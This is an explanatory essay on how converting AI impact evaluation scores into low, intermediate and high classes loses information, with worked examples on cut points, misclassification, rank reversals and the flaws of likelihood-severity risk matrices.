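# Presenting AI impact evaluations as low, intermediate and high classes: what is lost and what can replace them

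## How an impact score becomes a low, intermediate or high class

An AI impact evaluation assigns a score to how strongly an AI system, or a policy that governs one, affects people or society. Developers publish these evaluations when they release a model, researchers and auditors produce others afterwards, and regulators draw on both. The results often go to a panel of experts who must rate, rank, advise or decide. Before the panel sees them, evaluators often replace each score with one of a few ordered classes, such as low, intermediate or high. The score at which one class ends and the next begins is called a cut point. If two systems are in different classes, a reader can tell which has the greater impact, but not by how much.

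"AI impact evaluation" usually means an evaluation of AI's impact. It can also mean an evaluation done by AI, in which a language model reads a description of a harm or a policy and rates its impact. Both meanings apply when a language model rates the harms that other AI systems might cause.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses "social impact" in its usual sense. It reviews 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, covering seven kinds of impact: bias and stereotyping, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who prepare data and moderate content. Evaluators can often measure these before a model is deployed, whereas effects on trust, inequality or the concentration of authority depend on where and how people deploy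 it. Carbon emissions have a unit, but inequality of influence and loss of trust do not, so an evaluator had to construct the scale behind a "social impact" score of 64.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest scores are rates on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. If a model gives 35 harmful answers to 100 prompts, its score is 35 percent, but another 100 prompts of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different figure. The typical size of that error, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p from n independent prompts, or about 4.8 percentage points here. ExecutiveGov reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks evaluators in a draft to publish standard errors or confidence intervals with benchmark scores. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical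 Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) also estimate how difficult each test item is and how much each source of variation contributes to the result.

Other scores come from questionnaires in which each answer earns points, such as Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which federal departments complete before they automate decisions. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, describes a similar health questionnaire in which a person who never drinks alcohol gets 0 risk points, one who drinks four or more times a week gets 4, and the clinic adds up the points over all the questions. Moffat points out that anyone could devise endless other point schemes for the same answers. He defends turning ordered answers into numbers provided there is an external reason for each number. For example, a university may convert professors' ranks into salaries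 and average them, because the payroll fixes what each rank earns. It is harder to find an external reason for the points in a questionnaire about social impact.

People also rate impacts directly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. Each level had a written definition; "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The five most severe risks were nearly tied, with mean ratings between 3.44 and 3.49, but the experts' mean probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years ranged from 12.8 percent for false information to 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities. Even a mean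 on a fine scale can therefore obscure a difference that a panel would care about.

An impact score often combines several ratings. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) ranked harms by a weighted average of lay people's ratings, with a weight of 0.4 for severity and 0.2 each for plausibility, the number of people affected and the effect on vulnerable groups. A harm rated 5 for severity and 3 for everything else would average 3.8 with these weights and 3.5 with equal weights. Converted from a 1 to 5 scale to a 0 to 100 scale, those averages become 70 and 62.5. If the cut point between two classes fell between these scores, the choice of weights would change the harm's class.

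A language model can replace the human raters. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), one scores imagined harms before and after a policy. The scales for such ratings are usually short. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a study of how safe AI answers are for their users, rates potential harm on a seven-point scale, with each point labelled in words from negligible to catastrophic. A score may therefore be calculated from ratings that are already classes. In the study by Barnett and colleagues, experts rated the cost of each policy action as low (1), moderate (2) or high (3), and their average for giving users more control over their newsfeeds was 1.75. Rounding that average to "moderate" for the next panel would turn it back into a class.

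### Scores, classes and measurement error

The differences between cardinal scores are meaningful, so the step from 20 to 30 is as large as the step from 60 to 70. Moffat, following the psychologist S. S. Stevens, gives an example of a score that may not be cardinal, in which a patient rated their pain at eight yesterday and four today. The pain has decreased, but we cannot conclude that it has halved or fallen by four points, because the steps on the patient's scale may be unequal. The steps in impact ratings may be unequal too. Cutting scores into classes loses the most when the scores are cardinal, because when only the order of the scores is meaningful, there are no distances to lose.

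For example, six AI systems might have these cardinal impact scores on a scale from 0 to 100: A has 12, B 31, C 35, D 64, E 69 and F 97. With cut points at 33 and 67, A and B are low, C and D are intermediate, and E and F are high.

Each score also has a standard error of 5, the typical distance between the score and the true value. (For simplicity, this example uses the same error for all six systems, although the formula for benchmark rates gives smaller errors near the ends of the scale.) If the errors are independent, the difference between two systems has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), about 7. B and C are in different classes although they differ by only 4 points, well within that error. C and D share a class although they differ by 29 points, about four times the error. A panel that sees only the labels will think that B and C are different and that C and D are alike, even though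 the scores show a clear difference only between C and D. Giving very different scores the same label, as with C and D, is called range compression.

Reliability describes the error in a whole set of scores. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) defines it as the extent to which scores are consistent across occasions, editions of a test or raters. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a textbook from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, uses the word for a family of statistics. The most familiar is the reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects real differences rather than error. OnlineStatBook's *Standard Error of Measurement* gives the standard error as s√(1 − r), where s is the standard deviation of the scores and r is the reliability coefficient. The six systems' scores have a standard deviation of about 31, so a standard error of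 5 implies a reliability of about 0.97.

That reliability is very high. When Barnett and colleagues had six or seven lay people rate each of 234 AI harm scenarios, agreement between raters averaged only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect. But even when reliability is high, random error can put a system that scores near a cut point in the wrong class, and B, C, D and E all lie within 3 points of one. Zieky and Perie's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* describes the same problem in schools, where pupils just above and just below the line may pass or fail through random fluctuation. It advises test makers to ask what proportion of pupils would get the same result from a different version of the test, on another day or with other markers. If only half would, the results would be no more consistent than tossing a coin.

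### Three ways to place the cut points

To turn a score into a class, evaluators must choose cut points, the scores that separate one class from the next. In their guide for the testing organisation ETS, Zieky and Perie say there are no "true" cut points that perfect judges could find. Equally competent groups will choose different ones because a cut point expresses a judgment. In practice, evaluators choose them by one of three methods.

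They can divide the scale into three equal parts, which is how the six systems got cut points at 33 and 67. This method requires no data or knowledge of the decision, and anyone can check it. But a rise from 32 to 34 moves a system from low to intermediate without marking any particular change in its effects on people.

They can also rank the systems and put a third of them in each class. This suits a panel that has time to examine, say, only the top third. For the six systems, it happens to produce the same classes as equal steps. But a system's class then depends on which other systems are on the list. If three more systems join with scores of 75, 80 and 90, the lowest third becomes A, B and C, and the middle third becomes D, E and the new system with a score of 75. C drops from intermediate to low and E from high to intermediate, even though there is no new information about either.

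The remaining method starts from the action that will depend on the class. Zieky and Perie want policymakers to state which decisions will depend on a cut point before anyone sets it, and then to decide which mistake is worse. For a pilot's licence, passing someone who should fail does more harm than failing someone who should pass, so the cut point is set higher. For impact scores, where high means harmful, the same caution means setting it lower. A regulator that fears missed harms more than unnecessary audits might require a short review from a score of 30 and a full audit from 60. Zieky and Perie add that no cut point is needed if one of the two mistakes does no harm.

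Action thresholds are arguably the most meaningful class boundaries, but they are just as sensitive as other boundaries to small differences in score. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would probably trigger a duty to reduce the risk. Their experts put 18 of the 24 risks at or above that line if organisations and governments carry on as usual. False information is one of the 18, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 8.9 to 18.1 percent, which spans the line. If organisations and governments take pragmatic precautions, power centralization stays above the line at 11 percent and AI misalignment falls below it at 9 percent. Saeri and colleagues use 10 percent only as a reference level for description, and warn that small changes in the wording of the severity scale could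 move individual risks across it.

The table shows how each method classifies the six systems. Its last column uses a scale from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a 2012 manual on information security. The scale sorts the impact of security threats into five classes, and the upper four start at 5, 21, 80 and 96.

| System | Score | Equal steps (33 and 67) | Equal shares of nine systems | Action thresholds (30 and 60) | NIST impact scale |
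|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | low | low | low | low |
| B | 31 | low | low | intermediate | moderate |
| C | 35 | intermediate | low | intermediate | moderate |
| D | 64 | intermediate | intermediate | high | moderate |
| E | 69 | high | intermediate | high | moderate |
| F | 97 | high | high | high | very high |

The scores are the same in every column, but B and C are each low under one method and intermediate under another, and D and E each change between intermediate and high. Only the systems near the ends of the scale keep the same class under every method.

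The NIST guide contains a second set of cut points, with bins of 0–15, 16–35, 36–70, 71–85 and 86–100. B and C, which are in the middle class of the impact scale, would be in the second-lowest of these bins. NIST presents both sets as examples and expects organisations to adapt the impact scale, so the difference is not an error. But a panel that receives the word "moderate" without the cut points cannot know which range it covers. NIST also acknowledges that 70 and 71 are in different bins although they differ only slightly, while 36 and 70 share a bin although they differ considerably.

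### Why evaluators use classes

Evaluators have good reasons to present impact as classes, and the most obvious is the amount of material. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) presents an audit of AI projects whose four core interviews cover 68 topics and 218 questions. No panel or public meeting can debate 218 answers, so the auditors rate the outcome against a catalogue of criteria to give civil society an overview that people can understand and argue about. Readers who are uncomfortable with numbers can follow a label at once, and a busy panel can find the most serious cases in a long list without studying how the score was built.

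A quantitative assessment also takes expert time and effort, which NIST observes can outweigh the benefits. NIST adds that organisations receiving the results typically ask whether the numbers are reliable and whether the differences between them are meaningful. Early in a system's development, when information is vague, NIST considers a few verbal levels appropriate, because a finer scale would imply more knowledge than anyone has.

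This argument from false precision is serious. A reader who sees D at 64 and E at 69 may rank them more confidently than a standard error of 5 justifies. Classes prevent that mistake when both scores fall in the same class, but make it worse when a boundary separates them. Here, the reader sees "intermediate" for D and "high" for E instead of a 5-point difference.

A small set of shared words can give specialists from different fields a common vocabulary. Zieky and Perie recommend no more than three or four categories because people struggle to tell more of them apart. NIST warns that experts who rely on their own experience may reach very different results unless each level has a clear meaning or good examples. The middle of the scale seems to be the hardest part to agree on. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate how vulnerable various groups are to each risk, and counted a consensus if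 90 percent of the ratings lay within one point of the median. The experts reached consensus in 81 percent of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but in only 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable", even though the rule was more lenient in the middle, where three of the five possible ratings counted as agreement, compared with two at the top.

Finally, many rules need a cutoff. Officials have to be able to say, for example, whether a system must be audited, and a class expresses that decision. But the rule doesn't require hiding the scores from the panel. A regulator can order an audit for any system that scores 60 or more and still show the panel that D scored 64 and F scored 97.

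## Mathematical results: how much of a score three classes keep

Statisticians have worked out how much information is lost when measurements are grouped into classes. Cox (1957) asked how to condense measurements into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and recommended groupings for normally distributed (bell-curve) measurements. Eubank (1982), in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation*, pointed out that Cox's measure of loss is proportional to the variance that remains inside the groups. Survey statisticians minimise the same quantity when they divide a population into strata before sampling it. Hung and Kshirsagar (1984), in *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power*, discussed Cox's problem alongside several others, including how well grouped measurements distinguish one population from another.

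### The share of variance that classes keep

Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. A panel that sees only a label can do no better, in terms of squared error, than to guess the average score of the class. If every score is replaced by its class average, the total variance splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between the class averages + variance within the classes

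The panel keeps the first part and loses the second. If class i contains a share pᵢ of the systems and has the average mᵢ, and the scores as a whole have mean μ and variance σ², then

share kept = Σ pᵢ(mᵢ − μ)² / σ²

The six systems A to F, with scores of 12, 31, 35, 64, 69 and 97, have a mean of 51.3 and a variance of 798. With cut points at 33 and 67, the class averages are 21.5, 49.5 and 83, and the variance between them is 632. The classes therefore keep 632/798, or 79 percent, of the variance. Cut points at 30 and 60 would keep 87 percent, mainly because C and D would no longer share a class.

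The same formula works for a whole distribution. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the cut points for equal thirds are −0.43 and 0.43. The average of the top third is the height of the curve at the upper cut point divided by the share of scores above it, 0.364/0.333, or 1.09. The bottom third averages −1.09 and the middle third 0, so the classes keep ⅔ × 1.09², which is again 79 percent. In a median split, which divides the scores into an upper and a lower half, the halves average 0.798 and −0.798, so they keep 0.798², or 64 percent.

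Equal thirds are nearly the best choice. In *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions*, Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes (2018) calculated the few values that best represent a whole distribution. For three classes of normally distributed scores, these are −1.224, 0 and 1.224 standard deviations from the mean. The cut points lie halfway between neighbouring values, which puts 27 percent of the systems in each outer class and 46 percent in the middle. This grouping keeps 81 percent of the variance, slightly more than equal thirds do. A change in the shape of the distribution affects the share of variance kept much more than this change in grouping does.

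| Distribution of scores | Median split | Equal thirds | Best three classes | Equal fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all scores equally common) | 75% | 89% | 89% | 96% |
| Normal | 64% | 79% | 81% | 90% |
| Exponential (many small, a few very large) | 48% | 65% | 82% | 79% |

When scores are exponentially distributed, dividing them into equal thirds loses 35 percent of the variance, and about 95 percent of that loss occurs inside the high class. If the overall mean is 1, the high class starts at 1.1 and has no upper limit, so systems scoring 1.2 and 6 both count as high. The panel keeps the other 65 percent only if it knows the class averages, which are 0.19, 0.71 and 2.10. If it treats the labels as evenly spaced, as people do when they code them 1, 2 and 3, it keeps 61 percent.

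Moving the cut points recovers much of the lost variance. The best three classes for exponential scores put 64 percent of the systems in the low class, 29 percent in the middle and 7 percent in the high class, and they keep more variance than five equal classes do. But when extreme values are even more common, no placement of two cut points works well. For one such distribution, the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, Chakraborty and colleagues report that even the best three classes keep only 59 percent of the variance.

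Harms measured in deaths or dollars could easily have this shape, with many small incidents and a few enormous ones. An evaluator can class the logarithm of the harm, so that equal steps on the scale multiply the harm by the same factor. If the logarithms are normally distributed, equal thirds keep 79 percent of their variance. This helps a panel that cares about orders of magnitude, but the top class still covers too wide a range of harm for a panel that has to add up deaths or dollars.

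Searching a small data set for the cut point that seems to work best is risky. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, tried this with age in a trial of 207 patients with a liver disease. The "optimal" cut point was 45 years when they looked at age alone and 65 when they adjusted for treatment and three other factors. At 65, older patients appeared to have 4.2 times the risk of death, but when they chose cut points on one half of the data and applied them to the other, the typical estimate was only 1.8. They also report that trying every cut point and keeping the best raises the false positive rate from the nominal 5 percent to between 25 and 50 percent.

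### What the lost variance costs an analysis

If impact scores are normal and linearly related to something they might predict, such as later incident reports, putting the scores into classes multiplies the correlation by the square root of the share of variance kept. Three equal classes multiply it by 0.89 and a median split by 0.80.

*The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) expresses the loss from reducing scores to two classes as an equivalent loss of cases. With a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 cases, a standard test has a 78 percent chance of detecting the relationship. Splitting the scores at the mean lowers that chance to 57 percent, the same as keeping the original scores but discarding 30 of the 80 cases.

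The loss grows as the cut point moves away from the mean. Cohen notes that researchers often cut one standard deviation from the mean to isolate "clear-cut" cases, which keeps 44 percent of the variation. A cut at 1.5 standard deviations keeps 27 percent. An evaluation that flags only the most extreme systems and labels everything else "not high" therefore discards most of the variation, even though the flag may look rigorous. Cohen's figures assume normal distributions, and he expected real data to keep between 1 and 15 percent more.

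Three classes keep considerably more of the information in a score than two. In *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, Gelman and Park wanted to explain the link between income and voting to readers who do not know regression, so they compared the average outcomes in the top and bottom groups and ignored the middle. With normally distributed scores and 27 percent of the cases at each end, this comparison was 81 percent as efficient as a full regression, against 63 percent for a median split. They recommend it for general audiences as a supplement to the regression, not a replacement.

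Even 81 percent may be too high. *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variable is a bad idea* (Gelman, 2015) reports McClelland's argument that these efficiencies hold only when the correlation is zero. When the score predicts the outcome, score differences within each class add to the scatter of the outcomes, and a test that uses only the labels treats that scatter as noise. The loss therefore grows as the score becomes more informative.

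### Bits, and the argument that noisy scores lose nothing

Information theory offers another measure, the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A label from three equally common classes carries log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 can take 101 values, so it carries at most log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits. The label therefore keeps less than a quarter of the information the score could carry.

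That comparison flatters the score, because much of the detail in a score may be error. A defender of classes can say that if nobody can measure impact to the nearest point, nothing real disappears when the points do. To test this, we need the information about the *true* value. For normally distributed scores with a reliability coefficient of r, a score carries

−½ log₂(1 − r) bits about the true value.

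At a reliability of 0.8, a score carries 1.16 bits of information about the true value. The other 5.5 bits that a 0-to-100 scale could hold are error or unused capacity, so the defender of classes is right that most of the scale's apparent precision is not real. But the errors in the scores also affect the three equal classes, whose labels carry 1.58 bits in total and only about 0.76 bits about the true value.

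| Reliability of the score | Bits about the true value from the score | Bits from three equal classes | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 74% |
| 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.76 | 66% |
| 0.97 | 2.53 | 1.26 | 50% |

As scores become less reliable, the share of their information that three classes keep rises, but only towards 79 percent, the share of variance that equal thirds keep. Less reliable scores lose less information in absolute terms (0.13 bits at a reliability of 0.5, against 1.27 at 0.97) because they contain less of it.

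Cohen rejected the same defence from researchers who had argued that reporting a crude measure in two classes is more honest. He replied that grouping the scores leaves the measurement error in place and adds a second error, because cases with different true values now share a value. The correlation falls by the same factor whether or not the scores contain error. Royston and colleagues likewise reject the claim that two classes make an imprecise measurement more reliable, because the classes correlate less with the true values than the original measurement does.

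Avoiding false precision is a good reason to round scores, but to much finer steps than three classes. Rounding to steps of width w adds an error with a variance of about w²/12. If the standard error is 5, rounding to the nearest 5 points raises it only to 5.2, so an evaluator who worries that 64 looks too exact can report 65 and lose almost no information. Rounding to the nearest 10 raises the standard error to 5.8, and replacing scores with the midpoints of three classes, each about 33 points wide, raises it to nearly 11.

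### Errors near a cut point

B scored 31, which is 2 points below the cut point of 33, with a standard error of 5. If the error is normal and there is no other information about B, the chance that its true value is above 33 is 34 percent, because the cut point is 2/5 of a standard error above B's score.

C and E also lie 2 points from a cut point and have the same chance of being on the wrong side. D, 3 points below 67, has a 27 percent chance. A and F are too far from a cut point for error to matter. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six labels are correct is 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.73, or about 20 percent. So at least one system quite likely has the wrong label, even though these scores are highly reliable.

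The scores contain the same errors, but a panel that sees 12 for A and "31, with a standard error of 5" for B can tell that only B is a borderline case. Labelling both systems "low" removes this information. With a standard error of 5, a system has less than a 5 percent chance of being in the wrong class only if its score is at least about 8 points from the nearest cut point. In an intermediate class that runs from 33 to 67, only scores between about 41 and 59 meet that standard, a range that covers roughly half the class.

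Lower reliability makes the problem widespread. If true values and observed scores are both normally distributed, reliability is 0.8, and evaluators divide each into equal thirds, about 26 percent of systems land in the wrong third. Systems that truly belong in the top or bottom third get the right label 80 percent of the time, but those that belong in the middle get it only 61 percent of the time, because they can be misplaced in either direction. "Intermediate" is therefore the least dependable label, even if every rater understands it perfectly.

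### Tied pairs

Some panels only need to know which of two systems has the greater impact, and they can't tell when both systems fall in the same class. If two systems are picked at random from a long list split into three equal classes, the chance that both are low is ⅓ × ⅓, or 1/9. The chance is the same for intermediate and for high, so the chance of a tie is 3/9, or one third. With five equal classes, 20 percent of pairs would tie, and with ten, 10 percent would.

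In short lists, a slightly smaller share of pairs tie, because a system is never paired with itself. If a panel sorted 24 risks into three classes of eight, 84 of the 276 pairs would tie, or 30 percent. Among the six systems, 3 of the 15 pairs tie: A with B, C with D, and E with F. The scores in these pairs differ by 19, 29 and 28 points, well above the standard error of a difference, so all three ties conceal a clear difference. Ties would do no harm if they joined only systems that the evaluation cannot distinguish, such as B and C, but fixed cut points don't ensure this, and here they put B and C in different classes.

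Cut points that keep the most variance can also produce more ties than equal thirds. The 27/46/27 grouping for normal scores ties 36 percent of pairs. The 64/29/7 grouping, which kept much more variance than equal thirds for exponential scores, ties about half of them, mostly in the low class. An evaluator has to decide whether the panel needs to see how extreme the worst systems are or to rank all the systems.

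Ties are more common when both variables are in classes, as when a panel checks impact classes against classes of later complaints. *The Effect of Category Choice on Some Ordinal Measures of Association* (Agresti, 1976) examined this for 226 grids of classes, using a measure of association based on how often two rankings agree about a pair. With an underlying correlation of 0.5, a test on two equal classes for each variable was only 38 percent as efficient as a test on the ungrouped values, so it needed 2.6 times as many observations. Efficiency was 78 percent with four classes for each variable and 93 percent with ten. Across the grids, it rose almost linearly with the share of pairs that were not tied on either variable.

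### What a decision maker can lose

All these measures show a loss, and none could have shown a gain, because a label computed only from a score cannot contain more information about the true impact than the score does. This result, the data-processing inequality, holds for every distribution, any number of classes and any amount of measurement error. Anyone who has the score can work out the label, but not vice versa.

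The inequality does not cover labels that people give directly, without first giving a score. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments in which online workers either gave numbers or chose the larger of two items. When workers estimated the distances between pairs of cities and the researchers ordered the pairs by those estimates, 46 percent of the resulting comparisons were wrong. Workers who chose the more distant pair directly were wrong 17 percent of the time. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare by first estimating two numbers, so the comparison is not a processed version of the estimate. Experts who call a system "high" without scoring it may or may not do better than experts who rate it from 0 to 100, and only an experiment can settle whether they do.

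In the early 1950s, the American statistician David Blackwell proved that if one signal can be produced from another by discarding detail or adding random noise, without any new information about the truth, then a decision maker who uses the original signal correctly can do at least as well as one who has the degraded version. This holds whatever the decision and however serious each mistake would be. Blackwell's theorem also includes the converse. If one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the second must be equivalent to a degraded version of the first. A class is a degraded score, so an ideal decision maker never gains from seeing the class instead of the score. Real readers are not ideal, however, and some do gain from coarser advice.

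Classes can support a particular decision as well as the scores do if the same action is best for every score within a class. This requires the cut point to lie exactly where the best action changes. The share of variance kept is then irrelevant. Royston and colleagues accept two classes on these grounds in the clinic, where a doctor must either treat or not treat, but oppose them in research.

Although the classes discard 21 percent of the variance in the six scores, they are enough for a panel that must require safeguards for every system that scores above 67. The panel would select E and F whether it saw the classes or the scores. The 28-point gap between E and F does not affect the decision because both systems get safeguards, and the large gap between C and D does not affect it because neither system gets them.

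However, the condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose the panel wants safeguards for systems whose *true* impact exceeds 67, and believes that missing such a system is three times as bad as burdening a safe one. It should then act whenever the chance that the true impact exceeds 67 is above one in four. With a standard error of 5, that means any score above about 63.6. D, at 64, has a 27 percent chance of exceeding 67 and should get safeguards, but its label is "intermediate". The cut point should be at about 63.6, where the panel's decision changes, rather than at 67, the level of harm it cares about.

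If the standard errors differ between systems, no single cut point on the score works for all of them. Another system with a score of 64 and a standard error of 2 would have a 7 percent chance of exceeding 67, so the same panel should not act on it. Two panels with different costs would also need different cut points, so a label that suits a regulator may not suit an insurer who reads the same evaluation.

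Suppose another panel can fund work on only one system, E or F. Both are classed as high, so the panel can't use the labels to choose between them. E scores 69 and F scores 97, a gap of four standard errors of the difference, so F is almost certainly worse. If the panel picks at random, the system it funds will score 83 on average, whereas with the scores it could have picked F, at 97. The three classes leave out everything this panel needed from the evaluation, although they left out nothing the safeguards panel needed.

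A finer ranking would solve that problem, but not every funding problem. Suppose a panel must choose between D and E, the benefit of the work is proportional to the impact score, and the work on E costs 20 percent more. E has the higher label and the higher rank, but D is the better use of the money. If the work on D costs one unit, D provides 64 points of impact per unit of cost, while E provides 69/1.2, or 57.5. The panel needs the cardinal scores to see this.

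## Mathematical results: what goes wrong when classes are combined

A panel usually combines classes by averaging the ones its members gave, adding them up across several criteria, or multiplying a likelihood class by a severity class. To do this, it has to replace the words with codes, usually 1 for low, 2 for intermediate and 3 for high, and treat the codes as if they were scores.

### Averaging and adding

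Suppose three panel members score two systems from 0 to 100, with cut points at 33 and 67.

| System | Scores | Mean score | Codes | Mean code | Median class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 66, 66, 66 | 66 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | intermediate |
| Y | 68, 68, 10 | 48.7 | 3, 3, 1 | 2.33 | high |

X's mean score is 17 points higher than Y's, but Y has the higher mean code. This is a rank reversal, meaning that the order by class contradicts the order by score. Two members score Y only 2 points above X, but each difference counts as a full step because a cut point lies between the two scores. The third member scores Y 56 points below X, and that also counts as one step.

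Taking the median class avoids the codes but doesn't correct the order. Y's median class is high and X's is intermediate, so the gap looks even wider. Moffat accepts medians of ordered classes with some caution, since an even number of ratings can leave the median between two classes. With an odd number, the median class is always the class of the median score, so it can't reverse the order of the median scores (here 68 for Y and 66 for X). But if the panel cares about the mean score, choosing by median class gives the wrong system.

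Changing the codes to 1, 5 and 6 gives X an average of 5 and Y 4.33, and the labels give no basis for choosing between codes. Class midpoints put X and Y in the wrong order, with averages of 50 and 61, even though they seem a more principled choice. An average of midpoints can differ from the average score by up to half the width of a class, about 17 points here. If many members' scores are spread across each class, errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. For X, the errors do not cancel because all three members gave it 66, so the midpoint understates every score by 16 points. Agreement within a panel can therefore make an average of midpoints less trustworthy, when it ought to do the opposite.

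Adding up scores for different criteria also means choosing how much weight each one gets. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the project management blog Eight to Late, gives an example in which financial risk gets the largest weight, possibly because the project's sponsor is the chief financial officer. The CORE-MD score for medical AI also adds up ordinal scores.

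Adding codes gives every step on a scale the same value, whatever the step represents. Suppose codes 1, 2 and 3 stand for 100, 10,000 and 1 million people affected on one scale, and for losses of $10, $20 and $30 per person on another. A system that costs 10,000 people $30 each scores 2 + 3 = 5, and one that costs 1 million people $10 each scores 3 + 1 = 4. The first system scores higher, although its total losses are $300,000 and the second's are $10 million.

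Adding codes makes more sense if every scale is logarithmic, with each step multiplying the quantity by the same factor, because the sum of the codes then roughly tracks the logarithm of the product. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, adds roughly logarithmic ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, but Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, still finds the class boundaries a problem. One exposure class covers situations that occur "a few times a year" and the next covers "once a month or more often", so it is unclear which class includes a situation that occurs six times a year. A one-point change in the total can move a component from the strictest safety level to the one below, which Krisper says halves the development effort.

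### Multiplying likelihood by severity

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) follows the EU AI Act in defining risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The definition does not specify how to combine the two. Many assessors multiply them, because probability times loss gives the expected loss. When they have only classes, they multiply the classes' numeric codes or use a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a risk class to each pair of likelihood and severity classes.

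Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, with cut points at one third and two thirds, and the three classes are coded 1, 2 and 3. A risk with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.35 has codes of 2 and 2, which multiply to 4. A risk with a likelihood of 0.32 and a severity of 0.95 has codes of 1 and 3, which multiply to 3. But the expected losses are 0.12 and 0.30, so the risk with the lower product has about 2.5 times the expected loss. Adding the codes would give both risks a score of 4.

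Changing the arithmetic on the codes cannot solve this. Moffat points out that two pairs of ordered labels have no inherent order when one pair is higher on one label and lower on the other. For example, the product of two intermediate classes can be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.44, and the product of a low class and a high class can be anywhere from 0 to 0.33, so either risk could be greater.

In Krisper's example, a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week gets 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which multiply to a score of 6. A plane that leaks 100 litres every six months gets 4 for impact and 1 for frequency, so it scores only 4 even though it leaks more. Krisper puts the car's leakage at about 100 litres a year, half the plane's 200, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year. The plane therefore leaks nearly eight times as much as the car, which makes the reversal worse than Krisper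 says.

### Cox's theorems on risk matrices

The best-known critique comes from Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (this is not the Cox who studied optimal grouping in 1957). Cox asked how a matrix must look if its colours are to agree at least roughly with the product of likelihood and severity. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out three conditions:

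- Weak consistency: every risk in a red (highest) cell is greater than every risk in a green (lowest) cell.
- Betweenness: if likelihood and severity both rise steadily from a green cell to a red one, the path must cross a cell of an intermediate colour.
- Consistent colouring: equal risks have the same colour as far as possible. Lines of equal risk are curves and cells have straight edges, so no grid can achieve this fully, and Cox requires it only for red and green.

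Weak consistency alone rules out many designs. A red cell can't share an edge with a green one, because the curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge slopes downwards and leaves some green points above it and some red points below it. A red cell also can't appear in the bottom row or the left column, because likelihood or severity can be close to zero there, which makes the risk close to zero too. A matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

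If all three conditions hold, the whole left column and bottom row must be green, and the second column and second row can't contain red. This leaves only one way to colour a 3×3 or 4×4 matrix in three colours, and Krisper reports two ways for a 5×5 matrix. In the 3×3 version, the risk class is the lower of the two input classes, so low likelihood with high severity gives low risk, and only high likelihood with high severity gives high risk.

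Even this matrix ranks the risks in the earlier example in the wrong order. The risk with an expected loss of 0.12 is yellow, because both its classes are intermediate, and the one with 0.30 is green. Cox's conditions prevent reversals between red and green but not between yellow and either of them.

The matrix also treats every unlikely catastrophe as a low risk. With equal thirds, the five most severe AI risks in Saeri and colleagues' survey would all be green, because the experts put the chance of catastrophe from each well below one third. An evaluator can avoid this by changing the scale. Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) notes that the theorem depends on tacit assumptions, an important one being that the scales start at zero. If the lowest likelihood class runs from one in a million to one in 100,000, a sufficiently severe risk in the bottom row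 can be red without contradiction.

### How often the colours mislead

Cox reports that typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously" compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 percent. They can still rank many of the other pairs correctly. If likelihood and severity are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1, 43 percent of pairs have the same colour in the consistent 3×3 matrix. Another 12 percent consist of a red risk and a green one, which the colours always rank correctly. In the rest, exactly one risk is yellow, and the colours contradict the expected losses in about 1 pair in 40, or about 1 percent of all pairs. Under these assumptions, ties are therefore much more common than reversals.

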